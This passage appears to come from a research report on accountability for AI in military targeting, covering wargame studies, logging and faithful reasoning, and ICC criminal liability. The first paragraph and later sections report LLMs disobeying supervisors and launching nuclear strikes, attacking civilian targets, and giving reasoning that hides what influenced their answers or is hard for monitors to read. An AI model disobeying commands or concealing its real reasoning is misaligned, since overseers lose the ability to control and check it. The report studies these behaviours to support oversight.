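Agents can also exceed a clear limit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises simulations by Xu and colleagues in which LLMs disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and in which better reasoning did not remove the risk. A weapon that stays locked until a person enters a code would be safer than one that relies on the agent to obey, provided the agent cannot obtain the code.

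### Language models in simulated wars

In an early and influential experiment published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had LLMs play the leaders of invented nations, who could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, but other researchers have kept using the method.

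Drinkall adapted it to study targeting. He ran 90 simulations of an air war involving six nations. In each simulation, the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1) played all six. Every nation chose three actions from a list of 30 in each of 14 turns. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on objects with both military and civilian uses (such as a bridge or power station), and five on civilian targets (such as a hospital or refugee camp).

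At least one nation attacked a civilian target in 66.7% of the Llama simulations, about a third of the GPT-4o simulations and 16.7% of the Gemini simulations. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. No army could accept a system that proposes striking a civilian target once in every few hundred decisions, even though these strikes were a small share of the 252 choices in each simulation (6 × 14 × 3) and random choice would have produced about 42.

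The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths expected from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on past attacks. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that used single questions would have missed this increase. Thirty simulations per model is also a small sample. Even if a model had never attacked a civilian target in 30 simulations, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as one simulation in ten, by the rule of three.

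A deadline can substantially change a model's behaviour. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a time limit. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no time limit, but won six out of eight when there was one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have expected a cautious player. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the other features of those scenarios.

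GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because of Payne's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more drastic one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did once.

These experiments are better for showing that a kind of failure is possible than for estimating how often it would happen in a real headquarters. A model that plays a head of state has a very different task from one that summarises intelligence for a colonel. The list of available actions also matters, and Drinkall accepts that including so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. Armed forces may also configure a model differently from the public version.

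Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better in the same tests. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found LLMs significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but the models they tested are now old.

### Whether newer models are more reliable

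Companies keep improving their models, so some of these failures may already be less common. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with added legal difficulties such as human shields. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the situations where a legal constraint applied, and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%. Large models that anyone can download scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Most violations occurred because the model did not recognise that a rule applied. *WARBENCH* also reports that models committed fewer violations when they reasoned step by step before answering.

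The three smallest models complied 31.0% to 38.5% of the time. Small models matter because they could run on a drone that has lost its radio link. When the experimenters compressed one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, to make it faster, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. The compressed model still took an average of 17 seconds to decide on a powerful laptop.

These numbers warrant caution. Three of the nine models also judged the answers, although they followed checklists written by military lawyers. The paper dates its tests to January and February 2026, apparently before GPT-5.4 Pro was released. The results also mostly compare large models with small ones, so they are weak evidence that newer models are better than older ones of the same size.

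In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models from different generations 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, averaged 89.6%. The later GPT-4o averaged 95.4%, but GPT-5 Mini, a small version of a still newer model, averaged 94.3%. Gemini 2.5 did slightly worse than Gemini 2.0. Scores improved early and then leveled off, perhaps because the questions are too easy to separate the better models. For example, one question describes an attack that would kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer simply restates the rule of proportionality.

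GPT-4o's score of 95.4% also contrasts with its behavior in Drinkall's experiment, where it attacked civilian targets in about a third of the simulations. Recalling a rule in answer to a question seems to be a different ability from applying it over 14 turns of a simulated war.

Newer models are probably more accurate on most of the tasks an army would give them. But a model with a 92% compliance rate failed in 8% of the situations, 800 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 in the munition's specification. The comparison is harsh, because Li and colleagues chose legally difficult cases and a real workload would include many easy ones. An error rate too high for a weapon may also be acceptable in an adviser if reviewers catch most of the errors.

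Tests like these affect what people can later claim not to have known. Drinkall argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An official who picks the model with the worst record can foresee that there will be more wrongful strikes, though not which strikes will be wrongful. The colonel can foresee this only if the test results reach the command post. If the supplier keeps the failure rates confidential, the person giving the order is unaware of a risk the supplier knows about.

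## Whether a strike can be reconstructed afterwards

Test results show how often a system fails, but an inquiry has to find out what happened in a particular strike. After the missile strike on the warehouse, investigators could compare the coordinates in the order with the location of the crater and read the assessment the colonel had relied on. If software helped choose the target, investigators also need to know the software's inputs and outputs, and how much of these reached the person who gave the order.

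### What an investigator needs

Seven items would usually be enough to reconstruct such a decision. All of them are easy to lose.

| Item | What it helps to settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether the camera showed a bus or a lorry | The drone explodes before sending its last images, or the unit deletes old video to free storage |
| Model version | Which software to test again | The supplier replaces the model, and the log contains only the product's name |
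| Inputs | Whether the model had the newest reports | The log keeps the question but not the documents the software looked up to answer it |
| Output | What the model recommended | An analyst pastes it into a slide, edits it and closes the window |
| What the operator saw | Whether a warning reached the operator | The screen shows part of the output, and nobody saves an image of the screen |
| Time taken | Whether there was time to check | The log has the time of approval but not the time when the officer opened the file |
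| Who approved | Whom to question | A whole shift uses one login, or an AI agent replies in an officer's name |

Sensor data is the hardest evidence to preserve from a loitering munition that is out of radio contact, because any onboard recorder sits next to the warhead. Decision-support software runs on computers that survive the strike, so most gaps in its records result from people's choices about what to save.

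A single gap can prevent anyone from assigning blame. Suppose a missile hits Building 14, which the target file lists as a rocket store, and kills nine people who were sleeping upstairs. The investigators receive this log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Drone video of Building 14, 01:52 to 02:10, complete |
| Model version | Name and build number |
| Inputs | Request to assess Building 14, with the video and six field reports |
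| Output | The building probably holds rockets. A report from Tuesday mentions families sleeping on the upper floor. |
| Text on the captain's screen | No entry |
| Time taken | File opened at 02:14:10, strike approved at 02:14:55 |
| Approved by | The captain, from a personal login |

Forty-five seconds is enough to read two sentences. If both were on the screen, the captain approved the strike despite a warning, and a prosecutor could argue that this was reckless. If the panel cut off the second sentence, the captain never saw the warning, and the investigators should question whoever designed or accepted a panel that could hide it. The captain remembers one sentence. The contractor's specification calls for the full text, but the contractor has updated the panel twice since the strike, so nobody can reproduce what it showed that night. Someone may well deserve blame, so this is an accountability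 gap rather than a responsibility gap, and a saved image of the screen would have closed it.

### Technical, organisational and legal opacity

Even a complete log can leave parts of a strike unexplained because of technical, organisational or legal opacity. Technical opacity means that nobody can say why a model gave a particular output. Organisational opacity means that so many units and companies share the work that nobody knows all of it. Legal opacity means that somebody has the answer, but classification or trade secrecy keeps it from the people asking.

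Machine learning makes a system's decisions hard to explain. With older targeting software, an engineer can trace a decision to a rule that a programmer wrote, such as the speed above which an approaching object counts as a missile. A neural network contains no such rule. Its developers could save every calculation behind an answer and still be unable to explain why the network gave it. This was already true of image classifiers. An officer's brain is no easier to inspect, but a court can cross-examine the officer. Human Rights Watch wants states to acknowledge that the technical design of military AI creates new problems of transparency and accountability for violations, and Assaad and Dorsey consider models whose reasoning nobody can interrogate ill-suited to military decisions.

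Organisations were opaque long before AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at a site in the Iranian city of Minab in 2019, but the tool that held the note had no link to the official target database. American missiles hit the site, by then a school, in February 2026. Lawfare, a website on national security law, blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets rather than its use of AI.

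AI makes a strike harder to reconstruct by adding participants and speeding up decisions. Palantir has said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This division of labour may be reasonable, but it leaves a commander relying on several organisations, each responsible for one part. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must take responsibility for AI recommendations that they did not produce or review and "cannot fully audit".

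Governments also classified the records of strikes long before they used AI. The Pentagon has not released its report on the Minab strike, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for several months (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). AI adds another legal obstacle to obtaining information, because a private company may own the model and treat its training data and failure rates as trade secrets.

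A court or parliament with enough power can order a ministry to open its files or a company to hand over a model, but it cannot obtain an explanation if nobody has one.

### Why a model's stated reasons are not a record

An investigator can ask an LLM why it classified Building 14 as a rocket store, but the answer does not reliably overcome the model's technical opacity. The model generates that answer as it does any other, one probable token at a time. It has no stored record of the earlier calculation, so its explanation fits the conversation but may not be true.

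Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. A chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the answer depends partly on it. But *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how LLMs reason, describes models that corrected a mistake internally and left it in the written steps.

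Researchers can measure faithfulness by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint, and another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

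The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion and 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in 2025. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Academic questions, even at graduate level, are also very different from targeting decisions. But an analyst in a headquarters might give the equivalent of a hint by mentioning, when asking for an assessment, that the colonel believes Building 14 is a rocket store. The remark could make the model more likely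 to agree, while its stated reasoning covers only crates and tyre tracks.

The army's choice of which text to save also matters. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in only about 28.6%. A log of final answers alone would therefore have lost most of these mentions.

Some of a model's written reasoning contributes little to its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's final answer could be read from its internal activity before it was evident from the text. In two large models it often could, especially on easy factual questions. Stopping the models early on these questions cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, stopping early cut it by at most 30%, which suggests that more of the written reasoning was necessary there.

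An investigator also cannot reliably tell from a model's written reasoning which sentence affected the outcome. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve maths problems, then restarted them up to 50 times from each step of their reasoning to see how often they reached the same final answer. One solution contained two similar-looking steps that both raised the possibility of an error. The first made no difference, while the second increased the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other LLMs that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable.

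### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Investigators may be able to learn less from the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the flagship model on 3 September, reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought compared with previous models. Monitorability is how well an observer (in these tests, another model) can infer from a model's reasoning what that model did and what influenced it.

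Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly disappeared when the reasoning was longer. In one set of health questions, however, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers even though its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which is another reason to save both the reasoning and the answer.

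OpenAI also tested whether users could dictate how a model writes its reasoning, for example by banning certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

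OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and that OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary, unrelated text. Astra uses a "looped" design, and according to Fortune (2026), several outside experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the change in how well Astra controls its reasoning. None of this evidence comes from military tests, and it is unclear which OpenAI models Maven's users have. But an army that plans to rely on a model's written reasoning as evidence should expect the value of that evidence to change from one model to the next.

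### A legal justification written by the system that proposed the target

The Decoder and others have described legal evaluations of strikes, but nobody has established that an LLM writes them. If the model that proposed a target also drafted the legal case for hitting it, the document would be much weaker evidence than it looks.

The draft legal note would probably repeat any mistake in the recommendation. If the model overlooked Tuesday's report when it assessed Building 14, it will describe the building in the note as an unoccupied rocket store and correctly conclude that such a store is a lawful target. A reader who checks only the legal argument would miss the factual error. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that LLMs can produce "confident but incorrect outputs".

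The model would also see its own recommendation while writing the legal note. This resembles the hint that the models in Young's study acknowledged least, the claim that they had already chosen a certain answer. Multiple-choice questions can't show how often a model would leave such an influence out of a legal note, but there is good reason to doubt that the note is an independent check on the recommendation.

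A generated justification proves that a text existed at a certain time, but it doesn't show why the system proposed the target or what the lawyer thought about it. A lawyer's own note may not give the real reasons either, because people also write justifications for decisions they have already made. But a lawyer who wrote the note must at least have considered its contents, and an inquiry can ask the lawyer about them.

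The lawyer's changes to a generated draft would be better evidence. If the lawyer deleted "unoccupied" and asked for newer footage, the saved versions show that someone was thinking about the people inside. The log would also record a lawyer opening a three-page draft for eleven seconds and signing it unchanged. An army could get more evidence of its lawyers' thinking by having them write down their main concern before they see the draft.

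### The case that generative AI improves the record

Much of what people decide in an operations room is never recorded. For example, a colonel might ask whether an analyst is sure about a warehouse, and the analyst might just nod. A year later, the two may remember the exchange differently, and both have careers to protect. When someone asks an LLM a question, both the question and the answer are already text. Maven's users can already make requests in natural language (Al-Monitor, 2026), and the software could save every request.

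Investigators could then search the text and, after a strike on a clinic, find every earlier question about the building within minutes. They could also look for patterns that no single witness would notice, such as a unit asking about civilians before 40% of its strikes in March but only 5% in April. Similar searches of paper files and radio recordings would take months.

Saving all this would take little storage. Young kept the model's name, the reasoning, the answer, the response time and the time of day for 41,832 runs. If Maven's 100,000 users each made 50 requests a day and each exchange took up 20 kilobytes, the text would come to 100 gigabytes a day, less than many laptops can store. Labels would help investigators tell machine-written pages from human ones. The American agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products,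 according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*.

Investigators can also repeat a model's decision, which they cannot do with a person's. *Position* (2026) describes testing a model's stated reasons by changing the factor given as decisive and running the model again. If the model gave tyre tracks as its reason for assessing Building 14 as a target, investigators can remove them from the file and see whether the assessment changes. People also give false accounts of their own reasons, often sincerely.

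This argument is persuasive for decision-support software. It is much weaker for a munition that is out of contact with its operators, because its camera data may be lost even if the operators leave plenty of text behind. The argument also depends on what records armies save and who can read them.

### What the law or the army would have to require

Logging would have to be automatic and include all seven items, with the reasoning next to the final answer. It should also cover rejected targets, so that an inquiry can see whether reviewers ever refused. The software can expose tampering by adding to each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. Anyone who rewrites an entry then has to recompute every later code, and the last code will no longer match a copy that another organisation holds. Whenever a munition has a link, it could send a still image and its match score before the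 final dive. Where jamming makes this impossible, the army has to accept in advance that it may never learn what the weapon's camera showed.

Version-freezing means keeping an exact copy of the model, its settings, its standing instructions and the documents available to it at the time. Recording the model's name isn't enough, because the model may change. Young used DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and could not rule out that it had changed since the 2025 experiment. If the supplier's contract lets the army keep a copy, investigators could run the request about Building 14 another 200 times with the remark about the colonel's opinion and 200 times without it. If the model called the building a rocket store in 180 runs with the remark and 60 without it, they would know that the remark tripled the chance of that assessment. They would learn much more than they could from the model's stated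 reasons, though still not exactly why it gave its answer that night.

Independent access means people outside the chain of command can read the log and run the frozen model. An article in Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, calls for mandatory disclosure of algorithms in reviews after a strike, and for independent investigators with binding access, as in civil aviation. Secrecy makes this difficult, but a state can give investigators security clearance and let them work on its premises. The comparison with aviation is limited because international rules on air accidents aim to prevent future crashes and leave blame to other proceedings. Investigators of an unlawful strike would need to be able to pass their evidence to a prosecutor.

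That gives officers a reason to keep doubtful conversations out of the log. An officer who knows that the software saves every word may telephone instead. An army could require a complete log entry before every launch that leaves time for one. That rule would have delayed the strike on Building 14 until somebody filled in the empty field for the captain's screen.

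## Criminal liability of operators, commanders and developers

A prosecutor could use a complete log to find out who approved the strike on Building 14 and what that officer had read, but this wouldn't make the strike a crime. War crimes mostly depend on what the accused intended and knew, and people who launch a weapon that picks its own targets usually know little about the particular target it will pick.

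### The crime of attacking civilians

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people under its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges apply the treaty, divides the war crime of attacking civilians into five elements:

1. The accused directed an attack.
2. The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
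3. The accused intended those civilians to be the object of the attack.
4. The attack took place in the context of an international armed conflict and was associated with it.
5. The accused was aware of the facts that established that an armed conflict existed.

The third element causes most of the difficulty with autonomous weapons. The Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international criminal law, includes two ICC rulings on the equivalent crime in civil wars. In the 2014 judgment on Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel commander, the judges held that civilians must be the primary object of the attack. An attack on a military target that incidentally affects civilians is outside this crime. In an earlier case against a Rwandan rebel leader, ICC judges held that civilians need not be the only target. An officer who shells a village to kill its inhabitants is therefore guilty even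 if there was also a mortar behind the village school.

It is a separate crime to launch an attack on a military target knowing that the harm to civilians would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage.

This crime might be relevant to a strike that Scharf and Bazzy describe. In late 2023, Israel reportedly used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his intercepted calls. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would mean destroying several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Since the strike killed its intended target, nobody could blame the civilian deaths on mistaken identity. A court would ask how many civilian deaths the officers had expected and how much military value they saw in killing Biari.

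### Why "might" is different from "will"

Article 30 of the ICC's treaty requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness is probably not enough at the ICC, because a reckless officer thinks that civilians might die but is not aware that they will. Article 22 supports this reading, because it requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. However, Scharf and Bazzy cite scholarship arguing that Article 30 can include *dolus eventualis*, a concept close to recklessness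 in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard than the ICC when it tried General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Many national criminal codes punish reckless and even negligent killing, so an officer whom the ICC could not convict might still face trial at home.

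Under Article 32, a mistake of fact also excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element. The article doesn't mention reasonableness, although Scharf and Bazzy suggest that the issue for an operator who relied on faulty AI intelligence is whether the mistake was reasonable. An officer who foolishly but sincerely believed that a bus was a lorry did not intend to attack civilians. Judges would probably doubt the officer's sincerity, though, if the video had clearly shown passengers. According to the Case Matrix Network, an ICC chamber has held that judges may infer intent from the methods used in an attack and the number and status of the victims.

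### Four people and one bus

Suppose the colonel's munition is searching for artillery lorries but dives on a bus and kills nine passengers. A lieutenant had set its search area and launched it on the colonel's orders. The general above them had received reports that the same model had hit buses before. An engineer at the manufacturer had trained the munition's classifier.

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), an early and influential statement of the accountability problem, Human Rights Watch argued that a fully autonomous weapon could not itself be guilty of a crime because it has no criminal state of mind. It also argued that operators and commanders would escape direct criminal responsibility except in rare cases where they deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime.

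The likely results at the ICC depend on what each person intended or knew. "Excessive harm" in the table means the crime of launching an attack with clearly excessive harm to civilians.

| Person | Wanted civilians to die | Knew that civilians would die | Knew that civilians might die | Was careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | Guilty of attacking civilians | Guilty of excessive harm, if the deaths were clearly excessive | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
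| Colonel | Guilty, even if the lieutenant was innocent | As for the lieutenant | Probably not guilty, unless a subordinate committed a crime | Not guilty, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| General | Guilty, even if both officers were innocent | As for the lieutenant | As for the colonel | As for the colonel |
| Engineer | Possibly guilty | Guilty only in unusual cases | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

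If the lieutenant wants to kill villagers and knows that the munition will misidentify their bus as a lorry, launching the munition is much like firing a gun at them. Its autonomy is no defence, because the munition did what the lieutenant expected.

In another version, the lieutenant has seen the munition dive on every bus in an exercise and now launches it near a busy bus station to destroy one artillery lorry. The lieutenant knows the forty deaths will happen and regrets them. This fits the crime of excessive harm, but it fits the crime of attacking civilians less well, because the same ICC chamber treated making civilians the object of an attack as conduct, which the accused must mean to engage in. Still, judges might infer from the use of such a weapon in such a place that the lorry was a pretext.

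If the lieutenant knows only that the munition sometimes confuses buses with lorries, that is probably not a crime under the ICC's Rome Statute, and simply failing to read the manual is certainly not one. Obeying orders is a defence under Article 33 only if the subordinate was legally bound to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to search a district for artillery lorries would probably look lawful.

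The same rules apply to the colonel, who usually has more information and will find it harder to plead ignorance. If the legal review had approved the munition only for use at least two kilometres from a town and the colonel ignored this condition, the review would help prove that the colonel knew of a danger, but it wouldn't prove that the colonel knew passengers would die on this flight.

The general may have withheld the earlier reports from the colonel and ordered more flights. Article 25 covers people who commit a crime through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. A general who wanted buses hit could therefore be guilty even though the colonel and the lieutenant acted honestly. Article 25 could also cover a general who knew that the deaths would happen and would be clearly excessive, but probably not one who left the reports unread.

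Engineers are the hardest to convict. An engineer who secretly trains a weapon's classifier to target buses might, in principle, commit a war crime through the soldiers who use it. But a conviction also requires proof that the engineer was aware of the facts that established an armed conflict, which is difficult if the work was finished two years before the war. An engineer who updates the software during the fighting couldn't argue that the work predated the war.

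Liability for helping someone else commit a crime is also limited. Aiding and abetting under Article 25 requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and selling a product with a known error rate doesn't meet this test. The rule is broader when a group acts with a common criminal purpose, because a person who intentionally contributes needs only to know that the group intends to commit the crime. This rule could apply to an engineer who adjusts the classifier for a militia after learning that the militia is targeting buses. An engineer who hides failures to win a contract may be guilty of fraud under national law and may deserve serious moral blame without having committed a war crime.

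*Mind the Gap* was therefore largely right about accidents, but autonomy gives much less protection to people who knew what the weapon would do.

### Command responsibility needs a subordinate who commits a crime

Article 28 of the ICC's treaty seems to offer a way to convict the careless general. It makes military commanders criminally responsible under these conditions:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
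- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to commit it.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the authorities.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A colonel normally has this power over a lieutenant, whatever the organisation chart shows, but not over a neighbouring brigade.

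"Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one in Article 30, and it is also lower than the Yugoslavia tribunal's. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a preprint mainly about cyber weapons, cite the appeal of the Croatian commander Tihomir Blaškić. The judges rejected negligence as a basis for liability and required that the information available to a superior had put him on notice. Malik and colleagues argue that even the broader ICC standard may be hard to meet, because a system that acts at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. That argument would be weak for a general who already had reports of earlier strikes on buses.

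Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. An ICC prosecutor would therefore have a harder case against the civilian head of an intelligence agency than against a general who had been equally careless.

Command responsibility applies as usual when a human subordinate uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, because the weapon is only the means of committing it. If a lieutenant deliberately uses one to attack civilian buses, and the lieutenant's colonel sees the footage but does nothing, the colonel can be liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

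The case against the general under command responsibility fails if the lieutenant made an honest mistake, because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. Without one, it doesn't matter that the general should have known about the defect. The munition killed the passengers, but it can't commit a crime, even if it is described as part of the general's forces, because it had neither intent nor knowledge, and the ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

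Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute shows how easy it is to overlook this requirement. Mako writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but he later recommends it as a key remedy, making commanders liable if they should have known that a system was likely to commit violations. That rule might be sensible, but it would be new, since Article 28 does not punish commanders for negligently choosing a weapon.

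### Whether human mistakes leave the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objected in 2023 that honest mistakes in war already go unpunished. It is not a crime when a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle that he sincerely but mistakenly believes is an enemy tank. Heller argues that an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the gap when states use human soldiers, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

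Whether autonomous weapons widen the gap depends on whether one measures the number of mistaken strikes that go unpunished or their share of all mistaken strikes. Suppose human soldiers make 100 mistaken strikes in a campaign and prosecutors can prove a crime in five of them. Autonomous weapons in the same campaign make 40, and prosecutors can prove a crime in none. The number of unpunished strikes falls from 95 to 40, but the share rises from 95% to 100%. Heller has a strong point about the number, since there are 60 fewer mistaken strikes. A critic could answer that an army with no prospect of punishment has less reason to reduce the remaining 40.

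The legal researcher Marta Bo replied to Heller in 2025 in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and states have not agreed on how many errors by a machine are acceptable. People and software also influence each other, so it may make little sense to count their errors separately. For example, engineers choose the training data, and the software then affects which targets officers consider.

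Bo suspects that armed forces sometimes use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. She quotes research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can avoid feeling responsible. The specialist who estimated civilian deaths may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on them, while the commander believes the estimate was sound, and adding more software gives both something else to blame.

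The opposite danger is that courts will blame whoever was closest to the weapon. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. The lieutenant in the bus example could become a similar scapegoat.

Heller is right that an unpunished honest mistake does not by itself show that autonomous weapons are different. His claim that these weapons will make fewer mistakes is much less certain, given the test results for existing systems. Bo makes a good case for investigating patterns of mistakes, but she mostly raises questions about how criminal law should adapt. Judges had not answered these questions when she wrote, because nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system.

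### Four proposals and their weaknesses

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander traditionally has to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean proper design and testing, and intervention would mean monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary. Discipline would apply to the people responsible, since nobody can discipline a program. Programmers, procurement officers and operators could all count as the system's commanders.

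The proposal would bring in the "should have known" standard and a duty to seek out information, so an official could not escape liability by leaving test reports unread. But Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, which leaves no such crime. They believe that judges could adapt the law without a new treaty, but Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A supporter might reply that Article 28 defines who is responsible for a crime, not the crime itself, but judges would still have to identify the crime that the software committed. The proposal also stretches "effective control", because a programmer who delivered the software two years earlier may have no means of stopping a strike.

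Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories, based on the Katanga case. Prosecutors first charged Katanga as a principal, but the ICC convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly contributed to a group's attack on the village of Bogoro, including by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue that programmers and commanders who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system are in a similar position.

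The comparison is weaker than it appears, because Katanga helped people who intended to commit crimes, whereas analysts who honestly try to find fighters with unreliable software have no such intention. The software itself doesn't qualify either, since Article 25 refers to a "group of persons". Scharf and Bazzy would also include people who should have known what they were enabling, but the relevant part of Article 25 requires knowledge. If a unit does intend to kill civilians, the ordinary rules can already cover anyone who knowingly helps it, without treating software as a perpetrator.

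A more direct solution would be to criminalize killing civilians through a reckless attack. This would cover the general who read about the earlier bus strikes and ordered more flights without changing anything. Bo expects cases about AI to depend increasingly on whether people could foresee the risk, and on failures to supervise or intervene. But almost every attack near civilians involves some risk, so the law would have to define which risks are unjustified. Legal reviews could help by setting a maximum error rate for each kind of place. The ICC would probably need a treaty amendment, but a national parliament could pass such a law for its own armed forces.

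Gary Corn, a former US Army lawyer, worries about going too far in this direction. In *De-anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that soldiers should not be liable for unforeseeable harm when they use an AI system within approved limits or rely on one that has been certified. He accepts, however, that failing to monitor a system and deal with abnormal behaviour can make later violations foreseeable. A recklessness law could follow that distinction by sparing a lieutenant who relied on a certificate but putting on trial a general who ignored reports of abnormal behaviour.

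Strict liability would go furthest because it would allow conviction without proof of intent, knowledge or even carelessness. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake defend it by drawing on a broad form of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict members of a group for crimes beyond their common plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this broad form requires the crimes to be foreseeable. The UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply it to crimes from the 1970s, and the ICC's treaty doesn't include it.

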